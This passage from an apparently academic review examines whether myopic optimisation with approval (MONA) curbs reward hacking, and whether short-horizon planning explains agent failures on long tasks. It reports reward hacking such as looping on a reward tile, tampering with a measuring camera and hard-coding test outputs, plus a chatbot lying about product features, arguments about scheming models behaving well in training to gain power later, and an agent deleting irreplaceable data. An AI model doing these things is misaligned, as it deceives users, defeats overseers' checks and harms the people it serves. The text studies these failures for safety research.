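Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports the first premise but complicates the second. They adapted nine gridworlds for language models, some of which have a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters raised the observed reward without improving the hidden measure, and finer credit assignment did not fix this. They blame poor exploration, in which a capable model settles on a locally rewarding strategy before it discovers a safer one. In one game, GPT-5-mini, without training on the task, stepped back and forth onto a single reward tile instead of completing laps. Such a loop needs no long-term preparation, so a shorter horizon alone would not prevent it, although an overseer could refuse to approve it.

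Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *RLHS*, arguing that forecasts are the weak point because an AI system can influence what an evaluator expects. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. A purchase had a utility of −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and up to 1 if it met the requirement at a good price. When trained on feedback given straight after the conversation, Llama-2-7B earned rising satisfaction ratings while the shoppers' actual utility fell below zero. In one example, it falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution.

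Both measures rose when the evaluator first learned the simulated outcome of the purchase. The simulator can work without access to the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort the simulator's predictions.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering a user is a single-step exploit, which MONA does not claim to prevent, and that feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step exploits. Both results can be right because the agents differ in how much they control the evidence. The chatbot cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution, but the agent in Camera Dropbox controls the instrument that measures the outcome. Hindsight feedback is safer when the agent can influence the overseer's expectations more easily than the evidence, and approval is safer when the evidence is easier to influence.

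#### What approval costs

Because of the third premise, MONA excludes good strategies that the overseer cannot understand, along with bad ones. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably not have approved it.

Byrnes expects the loss to be severe for capable systems. Suppose an AI system designing an aircraft proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The overseer has to recognise that this question is more useful than thousands of similar ones, and that may require knowing almost as much about the project as the system does. Actions whose main benefit is information are the hardest to judge. Byrnes doubts that a system overseen this way could accomplish anything significant.

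Defenders can answer that judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, and that the agent can explain its reasons. The expert-policy result shows that MONA can improve on imitation. In the programming setting, it improved real performance because the reward it gave up was misleading. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised against using MONA on 2025 systems, whose exploits developers could mostly detect and correct. They recommended it where outcome measures are poor and undetected failures would be serious.

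#### When the overseer is wrong

Errors in approval have the same effect as errors in a terminal value. By the bound for one-step lookahead, errors of up to $\varepsilon$ can reduce the total reward by as much as $72\varepsilon$ over a 37-step run. The noise in the gridworld was random, but a human overseer may make the same mistake every time, and training would then reinforce actions that exploit it.

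Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with simple learned classifiers. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to exploit it, so the absence of the exploit is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges.

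Byrnes expects the agent's explanations to drift towards manipulation, and even disinformation where overseers can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an agent that learns to seize resources. He also accepts that the method solves a narrow problem, since it keeps training from rewarding the seizure of resources through its real consequences.

The fourth premise depends on the size of a step. In the programming setting, an agent could still hard-code the expected outputs in a single step. Developers therefore need steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them and that no single step can do unacceptable damage. This conflicts with using macro actions to make training easier, since a segment of forty commands can contain a whole exploit.

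#### Goals from elsewhere in training

MONA removes one incentive, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its earlier training and how it generalises. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with its own character might pursue exploits that MONA training does not reward.

Training an agent for approval could also encourage long-term goals. An overseer approves actions partly because of their expected consequences, so an agent that cares about those consequences will tend to earn approval. Byrnes argues that training could therefore strengthen such goals, and that they might diverge from the overseer's wishes in an unfamiliar situation. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith similarly argues that short training episodes can make goals extending beyond the episode more likely if the episodes are meant to produce long-term optimisation. A model with such goals could behave well in training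 in order to gain power later.

The gridworld provides some evidence that MONA can remove bad habits from earlier training. When the starting policy always blocked the camera, training with MONA taught the agent to stop. But the agent blocked the camera during training, where approval could penalise it. MONA can't correct a goal in this way if the goal affects the agent's behaviour only after deployment.

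## Whether the control account explains failures in long agent tasks

According to the control account, agents fail at long tasks for the same reason as a controller with a short window and no terminal value. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents that follow segment scores act as planners with a finite window.
2. Their scores omit or misstate what happens after the window.
3. Long tasks have important consequences after the window.
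4. Agents fail less often when they receive the missing information about the future.

### Are agents finite-window planners?

Premise 1 fits systems such as WebDreamer, which simulates a few steps for each candidate, scores the results and carries out one action. Wang and colleagues also apply it to ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which they treat as a greedy policy that follows a local score, such as how plausible the next step seems. But this description fits any policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because one can give that action a score of 1 and all others 0. The description fits even the best possible policy, so it can't show that an agent is short-sighted.

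Many of the agents in studies of long-task failures use no external segment score. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, runs whichever command the model writes and returns the output. The models in these agents may still have learned from segment scores in training. It is unclear whether the leading commercial agents use these scores in training or at run time.

Premise 1 could be weakened to cover agents without a scorer, so that it requires only that they choose as if later consequences did not count. These agents have no window or score to inspect, so the evidence would have to come from their choices.

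### Do the scores misjudge the future?

Premise 2 combines two faults, since a score can leave out later outcomes or estimate them wrongly. Lookahead or a terminal value corrects the first fault, but a wider search can make the second worse.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seer*, trained a score that clearly takes later steps into account. Their agents answer research questions by searching the web and reading pages. At each step, the agent's model proposes several actions, a second model predicts what each would return, and a third scores each resulting history. The agent carries out one action, receives the real response and plans again. The third model was trained on finished runs. If a run ended in a correct answer, the target for a history with $k$ steps left was $0.95^k$, or about 0.60 with 10 steps left. If the run was unsuccessful, the target for every history in it was 0.

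To check this score, the researchers showed GPT-5.5 the correct answer and asked it to pick the best candidate. They tested a 397-billion-parameter agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools. With four candidates, the one ranked best by the score matched GPT-5.5's choice 25% of the time, the same as random choice. With 32 candidates, the two matched 10% of the time. For a smaller agent on another set of questions, the match rate with four candidates was higher, at 41%.

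GPT-5.5 is an imperfect judge, because knowing the answer doesn't reveal which search will find it, and several candidates may be equally good. Still, the low agreement suggests that a score can account for what happens after a segment and still rank segments poorly. That supports premise 2 as written, but it suggests the problem is error in the score rather than a missing terminal value.

### How far away are the consequences?

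Premise 3 depends on when a run goes wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs, with 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on bioinformatics. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution.

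After the first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake. In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed terminal runs by seven models in three harnesses. The median run had 27 steps. At the median, the error that decided the result came at step 7, recovery stopped being possible around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs from five sources. The root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. A three-step lookahead from the root cause would reach the end of very few of these runs.

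But a consequence that appears late may have been easy to foresee. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to enter a project's directory at step 2. The command fails without printing anything, and the agent assumes it worked. It then builds a website in the wrong directory and discovers the mistake only at step 23. Printing the current directory would have exposed the error at once. A defender of the control account could say that the agent undervalued this check because its benefit came later, but it is just as possible that the agent never considered that it might be in the wrong directory.

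The definition of a fault can also exaggerate the delay. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it, and then continuing correctly, would have led to success, and it marks the earliest such error. Because this definition assumes the best continuation after the correction, the marked error can be an early slip that the agent could easily have repaired later.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring the remaining value. They ran Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 software-repair tasks and analysed 47 failed runs. For selected steps of each run, they restored the files as they stood after that step and let the agent continue many times with its remaining step budget. The share of continuations that passed the tests estimates $V^{\pi}$. Each run required 331 continuations on average.

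The largest drop in value typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. Runs became almost certain to fail a median of 6 steps after that drop. These results support premise 3, since an agent can lose a task while it is still exploring. However, the agent was only reading in 81% of the steps with the largest drop, which is close to the 75% share among all steps. Shen and colleagues suggest that the important event is often the interpretation the agent adopts, not the act of reading.

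They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run, using Rahman and colleagues' instructions. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, although in simulated repetitions even the full procedure found that exact step only 28% of the time. A process reward model trained on first-mistake labels would therefore learn something quite different from the remaining value.

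Many failures have no single turning point. Shen and colleagues classified 30 of their 47 runs as gradual loss, and Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs. A series of short-sighted choices could produce this pattern, but so could a series of small execution errors.

Automatic methods are also poor at finding early faults. The best of six language models in Rahman and colleagues' tests found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports accuracy of 19% to 26% for errors in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% for errors near the middle. The method often picked a later step, where a flawed plan first became visible.

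### Does information about the future help?

Zhou and colleagues' tests on GAIA come close to varying the terminal value and the lookahead separately. In some conditions, the system carried out all four candidate actions, so the scorer could use real tool responses. In others, it used predicted responses or none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for agents with 4, 9 and 397 billion parameters. (The row without responses presumably uses the same learned value.)

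| Method | 4B | 9B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 13.6 | 22.3 | 68.9 |
| Learned value, no response | 23.3 | 31.1 | 72.8 |
| Prompted score, real responses | 16.5 | 44.7 | 73.8 |
| Learned value, real responses | 38.8 | 45.6 | 71.8 |
| Learned value, predicted responses | 29.1 | 35.9 | 76.7 |

The smallest agent needed both parts for a large gain. Real responses alone added 2.9 points, the learned value alone added 9.7, and together they added 25.2. For the 9-billion-parameter agent, combining real responses with a prompted score worked almost as well as combining them with the learned value. For the largest agent, the differences are at most eight points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so a difference of about eight questions could be due to chance.

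Some of the gain may also come from having more candidates to choose from. The smallest agent reached 26.2% accuracy when it wrote four complete runs and a prompted check selected one. That was only 2.9 points lower than with four candidates per step and predicted responses. With 32 candidates, its accuracy rose to 41.7%.

Shen and colleagues also tested using value estimates to decide when to restart a run. They calculated that a controller that restarts when a fresh attempt has a clearly better chance than continuing would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, assuming it never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agents had continued. Restarting at the steps that the language models marked as mistakes would have lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points.

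These results support premise 4, but they don't identify the cause of the failures. An exact value helps an agent reject any bad segment, whether the agent proposed it because it ignored the future, misread a file or forgot an instruction. A restart also helps in all three cases. Most evidence that search or lookahead improves success has the same problem. Wang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by forcing each method's first action, but their questions mostly took two to four steps.

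Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, present evidence against premise 4. They gave nine vision-language models access to an exact copy of the environment, where they could try an action before taking it. The tasks were navigation, robot manipulation and two grid puzzles. With this access, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the agents to simulate before each action worsened the average results further.

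This is a serious problem for the claim that foresight is all these agents lack. But the agents had to decide what to simulate and how to use the results, with no planner to compare the candidates. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of its attempts. In the published procedure, a simulated action also uses up one of the agent's limited steps, which could explain part of the decline. GPT-5 did gain on the grid puzzles, from 77% to 89% on one and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo. The experiment shows that access to an accurate simulator isn't enough, but not that a planner with the same simulator would fail.

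### What the control theorems assume

Even if all four premises were true, the guarantees from control theory might not apply, because the results on sufficient horizons depend on assumptions that often don't hold in long agent tasks.

| Assumption | Software-repair agent |
|---|---|
| The planner knows what each action will do | It can try commands in a copy of the project but must predict people and outside servers |
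| The planner observes the full state | It has not opened every file, and some tests are hidden |
| The system can always return to its target at bounded cost | It can undo an edit but may be unable to recover deleted data |
| Each step's cost measures distance from the target | It learns whether it succeeded only at the end |

Replacing real tool responses with predicted ones lowered accuracy for six of the eight agents that Zhou and colleagues tested. The 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 38.8% to 29.1%. A controller also performs less well when its model of the dynamics is wrong, and longer lookahead can make the problem worse.

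**Full observation.** An agent can use its history in place of the hidden state, so a value function over histories is still well defined. But a fixed sequence of commands can't express a plan such as "read both files, then edit the one that contains the fault". The planner has to compare plans that branch on what the agent finds, or it will undervalue reading.

**Bounded cost of return.** In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents solved 72% of the tasks on which they had made a first mistake, often because a failing test exposed the problem. Agents on terminal tasks solved 19% of theirs. The researchers treat this contrast as directional because the samples are small. They also found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. In one run, an agent deleted the largest directory it could find because the disk was full, and that directory held the only copy of a long experiment. The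 benchmark still scored the run as solved, so even a perfect estimate of that reward would not have discouraged the deletion.

**A cost that measures distance.** Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps. Failure costs 1 at the last step, and nothing else has a cost. A planner with a window of $N$ steps and no terminal value then assigns zero cost to every plan until its window reaches the end. If an action at step $t$ settles the result and the agent can't repair it later, the planner detects the difference only if

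$$N \ge T - t + 1.$$

With Zhao and colleagues' medians, $T = 27$ and $t = 7$, the window would need 21 steps.

The horizon formula of Schurig and colleagues can't give a shorter horizon. It requires the best total future cost to be at most $c\,\ell^{*}(x)$, where $\ell^{*}(x)$ is the lowest possible cost of the current step. An agent that has done no work and has three steps left will fail, so its future cost is 1. But its current step costs nothing, so the condition becomes $1 \le c \cdot 0$, which no finite $c$ satisfies.

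A designer could instead assign a cost of 1 to each step until the task is finished. If the agent can finish from any state within $m$ steps, the condition holds with $c = m$. For $m = 37$, the formula requires a window of 133 steps. A window of 38 would be enough, because it only has to reach the finish, but that is still longer than the whole task. If an action can make success impossible, no finite $m$ exists.

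When a reward arrives only at the end, there is no reason to expect a short window to be enough by itself. But a planner needs to look only one step ahead if its terminal value is the exact optimal value. The control account can therefore still hold when rewards are sparse, but it then depends almost entirely on the terminal value, which process rewards often estimate poorly.

### Other reasons why long tasks fail

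**Accumulated errors.** By the $p^t$ formula, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. It can therefore fail most long tasks even if none of its choices are short-sighted.

Real errors cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At these rates, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run, and a 37-step run contains no mistake with probability $0.97^{37} = 0.32$. If errors were independent but equally common, the probability would be 0.16. Clustering thus leaves more runs free of mistakes but makes the others harder to recover. The figures don't prove that one error causes the next, because difficult tasks probably have more errors throughout.

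Performance can also fall faster than the simple formula predicts. *h1* joined arithmetic word problems so that each answer became an input to the next. Qwen2.5-3B solved 82.79% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would solve about 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Myopia is an implausible explanation here because getting an early answer wrong never helps. *h1* attributes the gap to weakness in skills such as keeping track of intermediate values.

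Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can process and from what the system remembers. A long task can fail because an instruction has dropped out of the model's input, or because the model no longer takes it into account. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns it must never touch the payments tables in a database and later proposes deleting one of their indexes.

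Researchers collected more than 3,100 runs in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, and made the tasks longer in controlled stages. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet dropped sharply, rather than steadily, once tasks passed a certain length, which differed between domains. Planning errors, forgetting and memory limits accounted for a substantial share of the failures.

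This is weak evidence for myopia. One of their two ways to lengthen a task, which they recommend for web browsing and robotics, is to combine several independent tasks. If an agent completes each task with probability $p$, its chance of completing all $k$ can fall like $p^k$ even though no choice has a delayed consequence. Their "planning error" category is also broad. It includes deleting a backup before the data has finished copying, which ignores a later consequence, but also forgetting to sort comments by votes, which has little to do with foresight.

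**Misread observations and unclear goals.** Zhao and colleagues assigned a cause to each decisive error in their 1,184 failed terminal runs.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Carrying out a reasonable strategy badly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
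| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Only the 3.7% of failures attributed to acting before basic checks look clearly short-sighted. Including every unverified assumption, because a check would have helped later, raises the share to 34.4%. The annotators had no category for preferring short-term gains to long-term ones, so they may have recorded some short-sighted choices in other categories. Even so, about a third of the failures came from missing knowledge or poor execution, which better estimates of the future would not fix.

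Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Before recovery became impossible, they responded to at least one error message or other warning sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. The warnings were about equally common in both groups, so the main difference was whether the agent acted on them.

The harness also affects performance. GPT-5 passed 34% of the terminal tasks with the mini-SWE-agent harness and 45% with OpenHands. Chen and colleagues argue that the harness often limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete. The 11-point difference could come partly from a harness that encourages planning, but it could also come from better tools, memory or error handling.

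### Do results from small models carry over?

Wang and colleagues diagnosed myopia mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model, in an environment with known and deterministic transitions. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that such findings carry over only partly beyond that setting. With 32 candidates per step, guidance raised GAIA accuracy by 28.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter agent and 3.9 points for the 397-billion-parameter one. The larger agent still gained 8 points on a harder set of web-search questions, from 34.5% to 42.5%.

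The kinds of failure also change as agents improve. Shen and colleagues repeated their study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its runs, half as many as the 27-billion-parameter model. Restarting when a fresh attempt had a clearly better chance than continuing raised the smaller model's expected success by 5 points, compared with 13 for the larger model, because the smaller model's fresh attempts were less likely to succeed.

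Both studies of restarts leave out the hardest tasks. The analysed runs came from tasks that the larger model solved two to six times out of eight, which account for only 84 of its roughly 380 failed runs. The 28 tasks (of 150) that it never solved account for 224. For these tasks, $V^{\pi}$ is close to zero from the start, so even an exact base-policy value can hardly distinguish good segments from bad ones.

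Models that reason before answering may also avoid one of the faults proposed as rival explanations, since their earlier errors did not cause new ones in Sinha and colleagues' test. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study date from 2025, and none of these studies traces step by step how the strongest agents of late 2026 fail.

Rahman and colleagues did improve more recent agents with Scout, a trained verifier with 4 billion parameters. It raised success on terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2% and on software repair from 75.6% to 78.0%. But Scout chose among finished runs, so these gains don't show that a score can guide an agent segment by segment.

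### An experiment that could decide

An experiment that separates myopia from rival explanations has to vary the delay of a consequence without changing the length of the task. Researchers could build matched versions of a 50-step software task in which the agent chooses between two file formats early on. One format would make the next step easier, but a component would reject it 2, 10 or 40 steps after the choice, depending on the version. Routine work would fill the other steps. The instructions would give the agent all the information it needs to choose correctly, and it could not change the format afterwards.

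As in the experiment proposed for telling a missing future from a wrong estimate, the eight candidates would stay the same in every condition, and lookahead would run in real copies of the project. Each format would appear in some of the candidates. The system would look ahead either 1 or 15 steps, then apply either a learned process score or an exact terminal value. The experiment would have 12 conditions in total. Because the researchers designed the task, they would know which format leads to success. In an ordinary repair task, they would have to estimate the values from continuations. With eight candidates at each of 37 steps and 64 continuations per candidate, a single run would need 18,944 continuations.

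The routine steps should be easy enough that the agent's own continuation is close to the best one. Otherwise, the choice with the highest exact optimal value could be one that the agent can't follow through.

| Explanation | Longer delay | Exact terminal value | Longer lookahead with the learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing future | More failures once the delay exceeds the lookahead | Removes these failures | Helps at delays of 2 and 10, but not 40 |
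| Score error | More failures if the score is less accurate at long range | Helps wherever the score is wrong | May help or hurt |
| Execution errors | No change | Little change | Little change |
| Lost context | More failures if the agent has to remember its choice | Little change | Little change |
| Misread output or unclear goal | No change | Helps about equally at every delay | Helps if it exposes the misunderstanding |

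Three more tests would check the rival explanations directly. Giving the agent a complete plan would test execution, reminding it of its earlier choice would test memory, and restating the goal and the latest output in plain words would test for misunderstanding.

The most informative comparison uses the 15-step lookahead. If the control account is right, replacing the learned score with the exact value should help much more at a delay of 40 steps than at a delay of 2, where the lookahead already reaches the consequence. If it helps just as much at a delay of 2, the distance to the consequence does not explain the agent's failures. With success rates near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the two gains would require about 200 runs per condition.
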